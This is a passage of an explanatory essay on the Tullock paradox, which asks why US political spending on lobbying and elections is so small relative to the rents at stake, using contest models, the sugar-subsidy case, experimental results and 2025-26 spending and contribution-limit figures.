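# The Tullock Paradox: Why Political Spending Is So Small Compared with What Is at Stake

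## What is the Tullock paradox, and how large is the gap today?

The Tullock paradox is the observation that people who want favours from government spend far less on getting them than the favours are worth. It is named after Gordon Tullock (1922–2014), an American economist who helped to found public choice, the field that applies economic reasoning to voters, politicians and officials. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where disclosure laws make political spending fairly easy to count. Congress and the federal agencies decide every year how to spend trillions of dollars, whom to tax and what firms may do. A company that influences one of those decisions can gain millions of dollars, sometimes billions. Yet the total that companies, unions, associations and private donors spend on federal elections and lobbying is well under one per cent of the federal budget.

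That fact has two opposite readings. Influence may be cheap, so that a modest donation secures a large favour and nobody needs to pay more. Or money may buy little influence, because one donation is a small share of what a candidate raises, the candidate may lose, and a legislator who wins may vote as she would have voted anyway. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) treats these views as the extremes of the debate, and points out that both regard a contribution as an investment on which the donor expects a return. Which view is right matters for policy, because even small sums are a reason to worry if influence is cheap, while large sums may be mostly waste if money buys little.

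### Rents, and the routes by which money reaches politics

In economics, a rent is income above what a competitive market would pay. When a government caps imports of a crop, the price at home rises, and domestic growers collect more for each tonne than they could if foreign growers sold freely. That extra income is a rent created by a government decision. Subsidies, tariffs, exclusive licences and overpriced contracts can also create rents. Other rents come from innovation. An inventor with a better machine earns more than her competitors until they catch up, and Tullock thought that kind of gain healthy, even when it drives the owners of older machines out of business.

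Rent seeking is spending money or effort to obtain or keep a rent without producing anything new. In *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), a collection of his papers, Tullock limits the term to spending on lobbying for privileges that leave society as a whole poorer. He excludes ordinary competition, which also costs money and ruins some firms, because it tends to make society richer. He also describes rent avoidance, in which people who would have to pay for a privilege spend money to escape it, as when a confectioner lobbies against a sugar quota. Published totals of political spending include both, so they overstate spending on rent seeking.

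American law treats lobbying and campaign contributions differently. Lobbying spending is what clients pay people to argue their case to officials, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to report it. A campaign contribution is money given directly to a candidate, party or political committee, and federal law limits its size. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026). A corporation may not contribute to a federal candidate from its own treasury, but it can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects up to $5,000 a year from each donor and gives limited sums to candidates. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, but the donations must come from individuals, in practice mostly the company's managers.

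A super PAC, by contrast, may raise unlimited money from corporations and individuals and spend it without limit, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Super PACs became possible in 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that restrictions on independent political spending by corporations and unions violated free speech, and a lower court then allowed independent groups to accept unlimited contributions (Outlook India, 2026). Some of the money passes through non-profits that conceal the original donor, so every total below is a minimum, and the size of the shortfall is unknown.

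### How Tullock arrived at the puzzle

Tullock came to the subject because he thought an estimate of the cost of monopoly was too small. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger had put that cost at 0.1 per cent of US gross national product a year. Charles Rowley, the economist who edited Tullock's collected papers, writes that Tullock instinctively rejected the result and then tried to find out why his instinct was right.

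Harberger had measured the loss from trades that monopoly prevents. Suppose a competitive market sells 1,000 units at their production cost of $10 each, and a monopolist cuts output to 800 and raises the price to $12. People no longer buy 200 units for which they would have paid more than $10 each. On a graph of price against quantity, the benefit lost on those units forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 200 × $2, or $200. Harberger counted only this triangle as a loss. The remaining buyers also pay an extra $2 on each of 800 units, and that $1,600 forms a rectangle on the same graph. Economists had left the rectangle out because the monopolist gains exactly what the buyers lose.

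In "The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft" (1967), Tullock counted the monopoly profit as a potential loss to society. If a monopoly worth $1,600 is available, would-be monopolists will spend money through the political process to get it, and competition should push their combined spending up towards $1,600. Ten rivals with equal chances could each spend as much as $160 and still expect to break even. This spending is a loss to society because the lawyers and lobbyists it pays for could have spent their time making something. If the rivals spend the full $1,600, society loses $1,800 in the example, nine times the $200 in Harberger's triangle. Economists now call the share of a rent's value that all contenders together spend competing for it rent dissipation. On the 1967 argument, with free entry and no advantage for any contender, that share is 100 per cent.

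That prediction makes small political budgets a paradox. Tullock raised the problem himself in a 1972 note, "The Purchase of Politicians", when American campaign spending was about $200 million. Ansolabehere and colleagues explain that, at a reasonable rate of return, an investment of that size could have yielded at most $250–300 million, while the public expenditure and regulatory costs supposedly at stake ran to hundreds of billions. Either donors were earning returns unavailable in any other market, or they were not buying the policies.

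The paradox dates to 1972, when Tullock observed that rivals spend strangely little. Some accounts misdate it to 1980 because that year he published his best-known article in the field, "Efficient Rent Seeking", which contains the lottery-like model from which economists derive a formula for rational spending. Neither the 1967 article nor the 1972 note could have used the phrase "rent seeking", which the economist Anne Krueger coined in 1974.

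In two of the collected papers, Tullock tries to explain why the rent-seeking industry is so small, and offers three reasons. Lobbyists have to disguise favours from voters, which forces them to use clumsy forms of transfer that leave little for the winner. Lobbying also becomes less efficient as it grows, and some people dislike it on moral grounds. He did not conclude that the damage was small too. A quota that gives a few producers a modest rent can waste a great deal elsewhere in the economy, whatever its sponsors paid for it.

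Tullock (1997) put the puzzle in its title, *Where is the rectangle?* The rectangle is the rents that, on the 1967 argument, rivals' spending ought to match. Rowley's summary of this article and two short companion papers includes two ideas that bear directly on the gap. The first is that voters are themselves badly informed rent seekers, who trade support so that each group gets the privilege it cares about most. If so, groups obtain privileges partly with votes, which a dollar total leaves out. The second is that subsidies, to farmers for example, lower the cost of production, which widens the gap by making the rectangle larger than the standard textbook diagram suggests.

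### The comparison in 2000

Ansolabehere and colleagues extended the comparison to the 2000 elections, for which candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent $3 billion. The federal government spent $2 trillion that year, including $590 billion on its own consumption and gross investment. The $2 trillion excludes the cost of complying with regulations. Campaign money therefore equalled about 0.15 per cent of one year's federal spending. The same calculation for 1972 gives about 0.09 per cent, assuming federal outlays of roughly $230 billion. The $3 billion covers two years of fundraising, so comparing it with two years of budgets would halve the 2000 figure.

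Their comparisons for single industries are more informative, since an industry knows which decisions it cares about. The contributions in the table include gifts from PACs and people who work in the industry, as well as gifts from company treasuries to parties. The figures in the last two columns come from division.

| Industry | Contributions, 2000 | Policy at stake | Contributions as a share | Policy dollars per dollar given |
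|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion of procurement contracts (2000) | 0.01% | about 10,000 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion of loans and price supports (2000) | 0.015% | about 6,700 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion of price supports (2002 act) | 0.13% | about 770 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion of energy subsidies (1999) | 2% | about 50 |

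These ratios look more precise than they are. Most of the $134 billion in procurement contracts pays for costs such as steel, engineers and fuel, and only the margin above what a competitive supplier would have charged is a rent. If that margin were 5 per cent (an assumption, chosen for illustration), the rent would be $6.7 billion and the defence firms' share would rise from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent. The $1.7 billion in the oil and gas row is too broad, because it covers subsidies to the whole energy industry. It also leaves out drilling rights and environmental rules, which may matter more to an oil company than any subsidy.

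The contributions column omits lobbying. If defence firms spent ten times as much on politics in total as they gave to candidates and parties, their spending would be about 2 per cent of the rent, assuming the same 5 per cent margin. That is two hundred times the figure in the table, but the 1967 argument implies that firms would spend the full value of the rent. The gap remains after generous corrections, though its size depends heavily on which ones a reader accepts.

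Economists would expect such returns to lead existing donors to give more and firms that have never given to start. In 2000, however, 40 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no PAC, and in roughly a third of all industries no firm had one. Ansolabehere and colleagues take this as a sign that companies see little return in giving.

### The sugar case

The most striking ratio in this literature comes from American sugar. Federal policy has long kept the domestic price of sugar high, which benefits growers and processors at the expense of everyone who buys it. In a 1985 House vote on a sugar amendment to that year's agriculture bill, the subsidy survived by 267 to 146. In a 1991 statistical study, the economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from sugar PACs made a legislator's yes vote almost certain. He also estimated that without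 the industry's money the vote would have gone 203 to 210, which would in effect have ended the subsidy.

In 1993 the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, estimated that $1.1 billion a year was transferred from consumers to sugar producers and processors from 1989 to 1991. Ansolabehere and colleagues combined this estimate with the industry's 1985 contributions of $192,000 and calculated that the contributions bought the industry more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar.

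The $192,000 seems to be the price of just the votes that changed, since it equals $3,000 times 64, the difference between 267 votes and 203. The industry's total contributions would also include money to legislators who needed no persuading. The figure also excludes whatever the industry spent on lobbyists.

The $5 billion return depends on the same estimate that contributions changed 64 votes. That estimate has to separate votes the money changed from votes the industry already had, because sugar PACs have good reason to give to members from cane and beet districts, who would support the programme anyway. If the method attributes some of that existing support to the money, the true number of changed votes is lower. Had contributions changed 60 votes instead of 64, the subsidy would have survived 207 to 206 without the money, which would have widened the margin but earned no return.

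There are smaller doubts too. A House vote is only one stage in making a law, and the Senate or a later Congress might have restored the programme. The valuation is also for 1989 to 1991, not the years right after the vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues use the case mainly to show how odd the investment theory looks when taken literally. If $200,000 brought a return of $1 billion, or even $1 million, investors ought to move money from other assets into politics, because even the smaller return is five times the stake and few investments do as well.

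### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Political spending has since reached records on every measure. OpenSecrets, a research organisation that tracks money in American politics, put federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.08 billion, the first total above $5 billion and 11 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation. Almost 15,800 organisations reported spending on lobbying. Bloomberg Government, which also uses Lobbying Disclosure Act filings, estimated about $5.3 billion, a difference of some 4 per cent that is too small to affect any comparison here. It also found that filings on domestic and foreign trade rose by 42 per cent in a year, and those on taxation by 20 per cent. Lobbying does seem to increase when the government offers more rents, but the sums remain small compared with the stakes.

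There are two main totals for election spending. OpenSecrets projected that the 2026 midterms would cost $11.9 billion, nearly 30 per cent more than those of 2022, as Outlook India reports. The advertising tracker AdImpact counted $12.06 billion after the vote, according to Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* (2026). The OpenSecrets projection covers everything campaigns and outside groups spend on federal contests, from staff and travel to television, while AdImpact counts only advertising, but at every level of government. The two totals can't be added together because both include federal advertising.

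Close to half of AdImpact's total is also part of the federal projection. According to Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, AdImpact found nearly $3.4 billion of advertising in Senate races and more than $2.4 billion in House races. Another $2.6 billion went to races for governor and about $3 billion to contests further down the ballot. Adding only those last two amounts to the federal projection avoids double counting and gives roughly $17.5 billion, which still omits what state campaigns spend on staff and travel. Greenwood notes that this was the first midterm to draw more advertising than a presidential cycle.

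Federal outlays now run at roughly $7 trillion a year, and the American economy produces roughly $30 trillion. The $11.9 billion projected for federal elections equals 0.17 per cent of a year's outlays, up from 0.15 per cent in 2000. Election spending has quadrupled since then, while the federal budget has grown about three and a half times. Half of the election total, which covers two years, plus a year of lobbying comes to about $11 billion. That is $1.60 for every $1,000 the federal government spends, and less than 0.04 per cent of the economy. According to Outlook India, $12 billion is about a quarter of the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency.

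Much of that money does not come from firms seeking rents. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) puts corporate spending on federal elections at $646 million as of August 2026, led by cryptocurrency, online betting and technology companies. The consumer advocacy group calls this a record, 40 per cent above the $461 million of the 2024 cycle, but it is only about a twentieth of the projected total. The forty largest donors gave $2.4 billion by mid-October, according to a Brennan Center for Justice count cited by Outlook India. One of them, Elon Musk, gave between $445 million and $500 million, not far short of the corporate total. Whether billionaires give to buy policy or as a form of consumption is a separate question, but a ratio that treats every dollar as rent seeking overstates how much rent seekers spend.

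Companies spend more on lobbying than on elections. The health sector, which includes drug makers, hospitals, nursing homes and health professionals, spent a record $868 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to OpenSecrets. That is more than Public Citizen's figure for election spending by all corporations. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and for poorer Americans, cost the federal government more than $1.5 trillion a year. The sector's lobbying bill is less than 0.06 per cent of that, so a change in payment rates worth six cents on every $100 would cover it.

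Finance, insurance and real estate spent $711 million on lobbying in 2025. Most of what the sector wants from Washington concerns rules on capital, lending and tax, so no budget line can serve as the stake, but its output is a workable substitute. The sector produces about a fifth of American gross domestic product, some $6 trillion, and spends about 0.012 per cent of that on lobbying, or a dollar for every $8,400. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for 2000, which measured contributions rather than lobbying. Neither $1.5 trillion nor $6 trillion is a rent, because both totals include payment for services such as medical treatment and lending.

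If the 1967 argument held exactly, rivals would spend the full value of what they were competing for, and the health sector's $868 million would equal the value of everything it could hope to win or defend in Washington in a year, including drug prices, hospital payments and the terms of Medicaid. Federal changes to these involve tens of billions of dollars at a time, so full dissipation could be true only if lobbying had almost no effect on the result.

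## How much would a rational interest group spend?

A rational interest group would base its political budget on how much it expects the spending to gain, not on the total value of the policy it cares about. In an invented example, a hospital association's members receive $1 billion a year from a public insurance programme, and Congress is debating a 2 per cent cut. Only $20 million is at stake, because the members will receive the rest whatever the association does. If lobbyists can raise the chance of defeating the cut from 50 to 55 per cent, their work is worth 5 per cent of $20 million, or $1 million. The association would lose money by spending more than that, even though $1 million is only a thousandth of what its members receive from the programme.

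Even $1 million is only an upper limit, and the association may do best to spend less. Suppose $200,000 pays for meetings with the legislators who are drafting the bill and raises the chance of success by four percentage points, while another $800,000 of advertising adds only one more. The expected gain is $800,000 from the meetings and $200,000 from the advertising, so an association that knew this would stop after the meetings. Its average return, total gain divided by total spending, would be four to one, but its marginal return, the gain from the next dollar, would be well below one dollar. Whether to spend more depends only on the marginal return, so a high average return does not prove that a group spends too little.

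Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, describes firms as spending up to the value of a rent multiplied by their chance of getting it, and also as spending until the expected marginal return equals the marginal cost. These rules agree only when competition leaves nobody a profit. Otherwise, a firm that spends the full amount allowed by the first rule only breaks even, so a firm that wants to make money stops earlier.

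The stake also depends on how long a decision lasts. If Congress must renew a favour every year, each fight is over one year's income, while a permanent favour is worth many years' income at once. Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking* that contenders may value a rent below its full future worth because they may have to win it again or a change of policy may end it.

### Tullock's contest model

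The hospital association could do its sums alone because the example fixed the effect of its money in advance. In practice that effect depends on what the other side spends, and the other side is making the same calculation. Tullock's 1980 article gave economists a way to solve both problems together. Two lobbies compete for a rent worth V, and spend x and y. The first lobby's chance of winning is

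x^r / (x^r + y^r)

and with more rivals the bottom line adds up every contender's spending, each raised to the power r. When r is 1 the contest works like a raffle, in which a lobby that buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 per cent chance. The number r measures responsiveness, how strongly extra spending raises the chance of winning. A lobby that outspends its only rival two to one wins 80 per cent of the time if r is 2 and 67 per cent of the time if r is 1. If r is 0, it wins half the time whatever it spends. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, notes that the same number can stand for a share of the prize. A farm bill might settle 30 per cent of the way from what taxpayers want to what farmers want.

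The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Corchón reports that the economist Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that it is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. Most are mild. For instance, a lobby's own spending must help it, and counting in cents instead of dollars must change nothing. Two are more doubtful in politics. The first is that only the amounts spent matter, not who spends them, but a legislator from a cane-growing district is unlikely to treat sugar growers and confectioners alike. The second is that the odds between two contenders stay the same when a third withdraws. Corchón's counterexample is a three-team league in which one team wins the title half the time, depending on its results against the weakest team, but would win every time if the weakest team dropped out.

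To find what each lobby spends, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of budgets from which no contender can gain by changing its own budget alone. Write p for a lobby's chance of winning. On average the lobby gains pV − x. Under Tullock's formula, one more dollar raises its chance by r × p × (1 − p) / x. The lobby should keep spending until that increase, multiplied by V, is worth exactly the dollar it costs, which gives

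x = r × p × (1 − p) × V

With n equal rivals, each has a 1/n chance of winning and so spends r(n − 1)V/n². Together they spend r(n − 1)V/n. Dividing this total by V gives the rent dissipation the model predicts.

If two rivals compete for a $100 million rent and r = 1, each spends $25 million, so together they spend half the prize. Neither can do better by changing its budget alone. When both spend $25 million, each has an expected profit of $25 million. If one cuts its budget to $20 million, its chance of winning falls to 44.4 per cent and its expected profit to $24.4 million. If it spends $30 million instead, its expected profit is $24.5 million.

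This solution exists only if r is no larger than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.1 for ten. Above that limit, the formula would have each contender spend more than its chance of winning is worth. A contender would do better to spend nothing, but then its rival would cut its own budget to almost nothing, and spending a little would become worthwhile again. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that two rivals above the limit choose their budgets at random from a calculated range, and that on average their combined spending never exceeds the prize. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) adds a practical reason to doubt that overspending lasts, which is that rent seekers misled once by an official about their chances will bid less in the next round.

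The table gives the model's predictions for equal rivals. The last column shows the chance that one of two rivals wins if it doubles its budget and the other does not react.

| Responsiveness (r) | Total spending, two rivals | Total spending, ten rivals | Total spending, very many rivals | Chance after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the prize | 90% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 50% | 58.6% |
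| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 10% | 51.7% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 1.8% | 2% | 50.3% |

Full dissipation, which Tullock's 1967 argument implied, appears only in the top row, with very many rivals. The number of rivals cannot explain the paradox, because increasing the contenders from two to thousands only doubles total spending. If the contenders are equal, spending of 1 per cent of the prize requires an r of about 0.02 or less, and at that value spending has very little effect on who wins. With $100 million at stake, each of two lobbies spends $500,000. If one doubled its budget, its chance of winning would rise by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth $350,000 but costs another $500,000. Spending ten times as much would raise its chance only from 50 to 51.2 per cent.

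Uncertainty about the number of rivals may also lower spending. Hillman and Long report that when r is below 1, contenders who do not know how many others are competing spend less in total than they would if the number were known and equal to the average. They offer this as a possible reason why rent seekers spend so little. The effect is probably too small, however. With r near 1, it would reduce spending to 1 per cent of the prize only if each lobby thought it very likely that nobody opposed it.

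### Why apparent returns are so high

In the example with r = 0.02, each lobby spends $500,000 for an even chance at $100 million. Its expected winnings are $50 million, an average return of a hundred to one, but neither lobby could gain by spending more. An investor who looked only at the average return would conclude that political spending was extremely profitable.

Part of that figure comes from a jump in the formula at zero spending. When r is 0.02, a lobby that spends one dollar against a rival's $500,000 has a 43 per cent chance of winning, but a lobby that spends nothing has no chance. Corchón calls this jump an unpleasant implication of requiring that the chances not depend on the unit of money. Legislatures don't work that way, since a bill may pass or fail on its merits even if nobody lobbies.

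A more realistic version keeps r at 1 but lets money decide only a fiftieth of the outcome. Voters, party loyalty and the merits of the case settle the rest, so each side has a 49 per cent chance before anyone spends a dollar. The two lobbies compete over the remaining two percentage points, worth $2 million, and by the formula each spends a quarter of that, or $500,000. Doubling one budget raises the chance from 50 to 50.3 per cent, as before. However, a lobby that stopped spending would lose only one percentage point, worth $1 million, and save $500,000, so its true average return is two to one. The earlier figure of a hundred to one counted the whole value of the policy as a return on lobbying, although the lobby could have expected most of that value without spending anything.

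Counting only winners inflates returns further. Tollison retells a lottery that the legal scholar Richard Posner described in 1975. Ten bidders each spend $10,000 for a one-in-ten chance at a rent of $100,000, which adds up to full dissipation. The winner, though, has turned $10,000 into $100,000, and a study of that firm alone would report a tenfold return and ask why nobody else had thought of bidding. The nine losers leave no subsidy or contract to measure, so they rarely appear in such studies. (In Tullock's model with r = 1 the ten would each spend $9,000, which leaves them a small expected profit and gives the winner a return of eleven to one.)

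The same error occurs when one organisation makes many attempts. A firm that spends $1 million on each of twenty bills and wins one worth $100 million has earned five dollars for each dollar spent, not a hundred.

Selection can inflate a return only in proportion to how unlikely the win was. Selection alone could explain the sugar industry's return of $26,000 per dollar only if the subsidy's chance of surviving had been 1 in 26,000, but the House kept it by a wide margin.

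### Unequal stakes

The table assumed that every contender valued the prize equally. Most political fights are lopsided, and in a lopsided fight spending can be low even when r is high. Suppose r is 1 and a chemical company would gain $1 billion from a looser pollution rule, while the only organised opponent, a small water utility, would lose $10 million.

With two sides, one side's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so p × (1 − p) is the same for both and each spends in proportion to its stake. The company therefore spends a hundred times as much as the utility and wins 99 per cent of the time. If the two stakes are V1 and V2, total spending is V1V2/(V1 + V2), a formula that Hillman and Long also derive. Here the total is $9.9 million, or 1 per cent of what the company stands to gain. The company spends $9.8 million of it and the utility about $98,000.

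The utility spends little because matching the company would cost almost its entire $10 million stake for an even chance of saving it. Against an opponent with the same $10 million at stake, it would spend $2.5 million, twenty-five times what it spends against the company. The company has no reason to spend more either, since doubling its budget would cost another $9.8 million and raise its chance of winning from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, a gain of $4.9 million. The two sides' combined spending is always less than the smaller stake, however large the other is.

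The contender with more at stake can even do better by competing than by getting an even chance of the prize at no cost. Corchón shows that this happens when its stake is more than about 2.4 times its opponent's. The chemical company expects $980 million from the contest and would expect $500 million from a coin toss.

Smaller stakeholders may not take part at all. If two firms with $1 billion each at stake together spend $500 million, a third firm's first dollar buys one chance in 500 million, which is worth less than a dollar to any firm with under $500 million at stake. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, argue that such differences explain why political contests have few contenders and why those contenders spend little relative to the prizes. Unequal stakes also limit spending if the raffle is replaced by a contest that the higher spender always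 wins, which Hillman and Long treat as the limit when r becomes very large. The chemical company would then never spend more than the utility's $10 million stake, and by their formulas the two sides together would spend about $5 million on average.

Participation is also evidence about r. If r is below 1, the first dollar has an enormous effect in Tullock's formula, so every interested party should spend something. Yet many of the largest American companies had no PAC in 2000. Tullock's formula with r below 1 can explain this only if entering politics also has a fixed cost. Models with r = 1 predict that some groups will abstain even without a fixed cost, either because they face a strong rival or because money decides only a small part of the outcome.

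Unequal stakes cannot explain every case of low spending. For total spending to be about 1 per cent of the larger stake, the best-organised opponent must have about a hundredth as much to lose. That may be true of a technical rule that harms a few small firms, but it is less likely for a subsidy, because taxpayers or consumers together lose at least as much as the recipients gain. If sugar buyers had acted as a single lobby in a contest with r = 1, the two sides would have spent at least half the value of the programme. Unequal stakes can explain low spending on subsidies only if the losers don't act together, which is usually the case when each loses a few dollars a year.

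### How people spend in laboratory contests

In an experiment published in 1989, Millner and Pratt tested the model by paying pairs of volunteers to compete for a prize worth $8. With r = 1, the predicted spending was $2 each, for a total of 50 per cent of the prize, and the players spent $2.24 each, or 56 per cent in total. With r = 3, they spent a total of 84 per cent. Millner and Pratt compared that result with a prediction of 150 per cent, which comes from applying the formula when r is above the limit where it holds. Baye and colleagues showed that the result fits the correct solution, in which total spending cannot exceed the prize on average.

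Later experiments found larger overspending. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found in a review of the literature that the median contest drew 72 per cent more than the equilibrium prediction. For two rivals with r = 1, that would mean spending 86 per cent of the prize instead of 50. The reasons he considers include mistakes in reasoning, misjudged probabilities and the pleasure of winning for its own sake. The model is better at predicting how spending changes. According to Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, most such predictions hold despite the overspending, including the discouragement effect, in which a weaker contender gives up when it faces a strong one. The water utility's tiny budget illustrates that effect.

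These results make the paradox harder to explain. If lobbies overspent as much as the typical volunteer, total spending of 1 per cent of the prize would imply an r of about 0.012 instead of 0.02, so money would matter even less. Laboratory experiments cannot show the value of r for Congress, however, because the experimenter chooses it and the players know the rule, whereas lobbies have to guess it. Makovi cites an objection by the economist Pasour that rent seekers are so uncertain about the size of a rent and their chance of getting it that economists cannot predict from theory whether they will spend more or less than it is worth.

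### Two explanations for the same total

The model can therefore produce a political budget of about 1 per cent of the stake in two very different ways. The table compares them, and the last row covers the case where an outsider spends $10 million to support one side before the other can react.

| | Money has little effect | The opponent is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (r) | 0.02 | 1 |
| Stakes of the two sides | $1 billion and $1 billion | $1 billion and $10 million |
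| Spending by each side | $5 million and $5 million | $9.8 million and $98,000 |
| Total spending | $10 million | $9.9 million |
| Second side's chance of winning | 50% | 1% |
| Its chance after an outsider adds $10 million | 50.5% | 51% |

The totals are almost identical, but the outsider's $10 million buys half a percentage point in one case and fifty points in the other. If money has little effect, spending is low because spending more would gain little, and a newcomer with a large budget would mostly waste it. If the opponent is weak, influence is cheap, and spending stays low only because nobody with a comparable stake has entered the contest.

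The price would not stay low once the favourite noticed the newcomer. If r = 1, a company with $1 billion at stake and an opponent with $10.1 million to spend would do best to raise its budget from $9.8 million to about $90 million, which would bring its chance of winning back to 90 per cent. Two contenders with $1 billion each at stake would end up spending $500 million between them, fifty times the original total. If r = 0.02, the favourite would make almost no response, because the newcomer's spending would barely reduce its chance of winning.

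Published totals are not enough to distinguish these cases, but it could be done with data on how spending divides between the sides and how often the side with more at stake wins. When one side is weak, nearly all the spending comes from the other. If the stakes are $1 billion and $10 million, the side with more at stake outspends its opponent a hundred to one whether r is 1 or 0.02, but it wins 99 per cent of the time when r = 1 and only 52 per cent when r = 0.02.

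## Do legal limits hold spending down, or push it out of sight?

The contest model assumes that each lobby can spend as much as it likes, but American law sets limits, at least in elections. A donor who has reached a legal limit has to stop, no matter how much another dollar might win. If these limits are why political budgets are small, we can't tell from their size whether influence is cheap or money buys little of it.

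Legal limits could explain the gap in two ways. They might hold spending down, in which case donors should be giving at or near the maximum and should spend heavily once a court removes a limit. Or donors might get around the limits, in which case much of the missing money is being spent but does not appear in the records.

### The rules in 2025–26

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits, which depend on who gives and who receives. The table's figures for candidates and parties come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

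| Recipient | From an individual | From a company's PAC | From the company's own funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election | Banned |
| National party committee (general account) | $44,300 a year | $15,000 a year | Banned |
| Super PAC | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Lobbyists | No limit | Not applicable | No limit |

One person can give a nominee $7,000, because the primary and general elections have separate limits. The same person can give a party up to about $1.06 million a year. Each party has three national committees with separate limits, and the committees also have accounts for buildings, legal costs and the presidential convention that accept up to $132,900 each.

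Federal contractors face a stricter rule. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*, they may not give to any party, candidate or committee, including super PACs. A defence firm can still run a PAC on its managers' donations and hire as many lobbyists as it likes.

Federal bribery law forbids giving an official something of value in return for an official act, with a penalty of up to fifteen years in prison. Since *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), an official act has to be a formal use of government power, so arranging a meeting for a donor does not count. Donors may therefore pay for access but not for a vote, and no court will enforce a politician's promise to them.

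Bribery law also adds a cost that spending totals leave out. Suppose a firm considers a $100,000 bribe and faces a 1 per cent chance of a conviction that would cost it $200 million. The expected cost, including the bribe, is $2.1 million, or twenty-one times the bribe. This risk may well explain why so few firms try to buy votes outright, but not why they spend so little on legal forms of influence.

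### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed another limit, the cap on coordinated spending, in which a party pays for something such as a television advertisement in consultation with its candidate. Parties could already spend without limit if they acted independently of the candidate. The cap was $65,300 for most House nominees and up to about $4.1 million for Senate nominees in the most populous states, according to *NRSC v. FEC*, a note by lawyers at the firm Skadden (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026).

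In a 6–3 opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the Court held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of a contribution for official action, or the appearance of such an exchange (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). It overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld the cap on coordinated party spending, partly because a donor who had reached the limit for a candidate might route a larger gift through the party. The majority thought other rules already dealt with this. A gift to the party that is earmarked for a particular candidate counts towards the candidate limit, and parties must disclose their donors.

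Lawyers for the Democratic Party, who defended the cap, called the potential for corruption obvious, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). The dispute is largely about whether the earmarking rule works against unwritten understandings, since a donor who gives a party committee $44,300 may not need to name the candidate she wants to help.

Parties used the new freedom immediately. From July to September, Republican committees put about $137 million into coordinated spending on House and Senate races and Democratic committees about $55 million, according to Reuters figures cited by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026). Together they exceeded the old limits by more than $172 million and spent nearly eight times as much as in the same months of 2022. The old limits had clearly restricted coordinated spending. But $172 million is only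 about 1.4 per cent of the projected cost of the 2026 federal elections, and parties might have spent some of it independently anyway. The ruling also did little for companies seeking rents because, as Hong and colleagues note, national parties still may not accept corporate money.

### How much room donors left under the limits

Limits on PAC contributions to candidates have mattered much less. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that in the 2000 elections only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum of $10,000 for the two-year cycle, and the average was $1,700. If PACs had given the maximum to every candidate they already supported, their total would have been six times as large. If all 2,300 active corporate, union and trade PACs had given the maximum to each of the roughly 420 incumbents seeking re-election to the House or Senate, the total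 would have been about $10 billion, 40 times what they gave.

The fortyfold figure overstates how much more PACs could have given. To reach it, each PAC would have needed $4.2 million. A company PAC would have had to persuade 420 managers to give the maximum of $5,000 in both years, which most companies could not expect. The real limit for many PACs may be how much their managers will donate.

Even so, companies passed up an easy way to give more. PACs spent $579 million in 2000, but only $281 million went to candidates or was spent on their behalf. Most of the rest went on overheads, and some went on other political activities such as messages to members. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculate that organisations could have almost doubled their contributions by paying the overheads themselves, without raising more money from managers or members. Companies would have done this if legal limits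 had been holding their contributions down.

Congress has never indexed the PAC limit to inflation, so it is still $5,000 per election. Prices have risen by about 90 per cent since 2000. If the average PAC contribution, then $1,700, had kept pace, it would now be roughly $3,200, which is less than a third of the $10,000 maximum for a primary and general election combined.

Companies could also spend through channels that had no limit. They could give parties unlimited "soft money", officially for party building and non-federal elections, until a 2002 law restricted it. In the 2000 cycle, corporations, unions and other associations together spent about $380 million from their own treasuries on soft money and independent campaigning. Lobbying has no cap either. If the limits on gifts were all that kept companies from spending profitably, they would have moved money into lobbying until another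 dollar there earned no more than it would elsewhere.

In 2000, few companies gave the maximum to the legislators they lobbied. This is evidence against one good objection to the argument above, that a limit on gifts would also make lobbying less worthwhile because a contribution may secure the meeting at which the lobbyist makes the case. If that were so, companies would give the maximum to those legislators.

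### What happened after 2010

Two court rulings in 2010, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, made super PACs possible. If the old rules had been holding back a large demand for influence, corporate political spending should have risen sharply soon afterwards.

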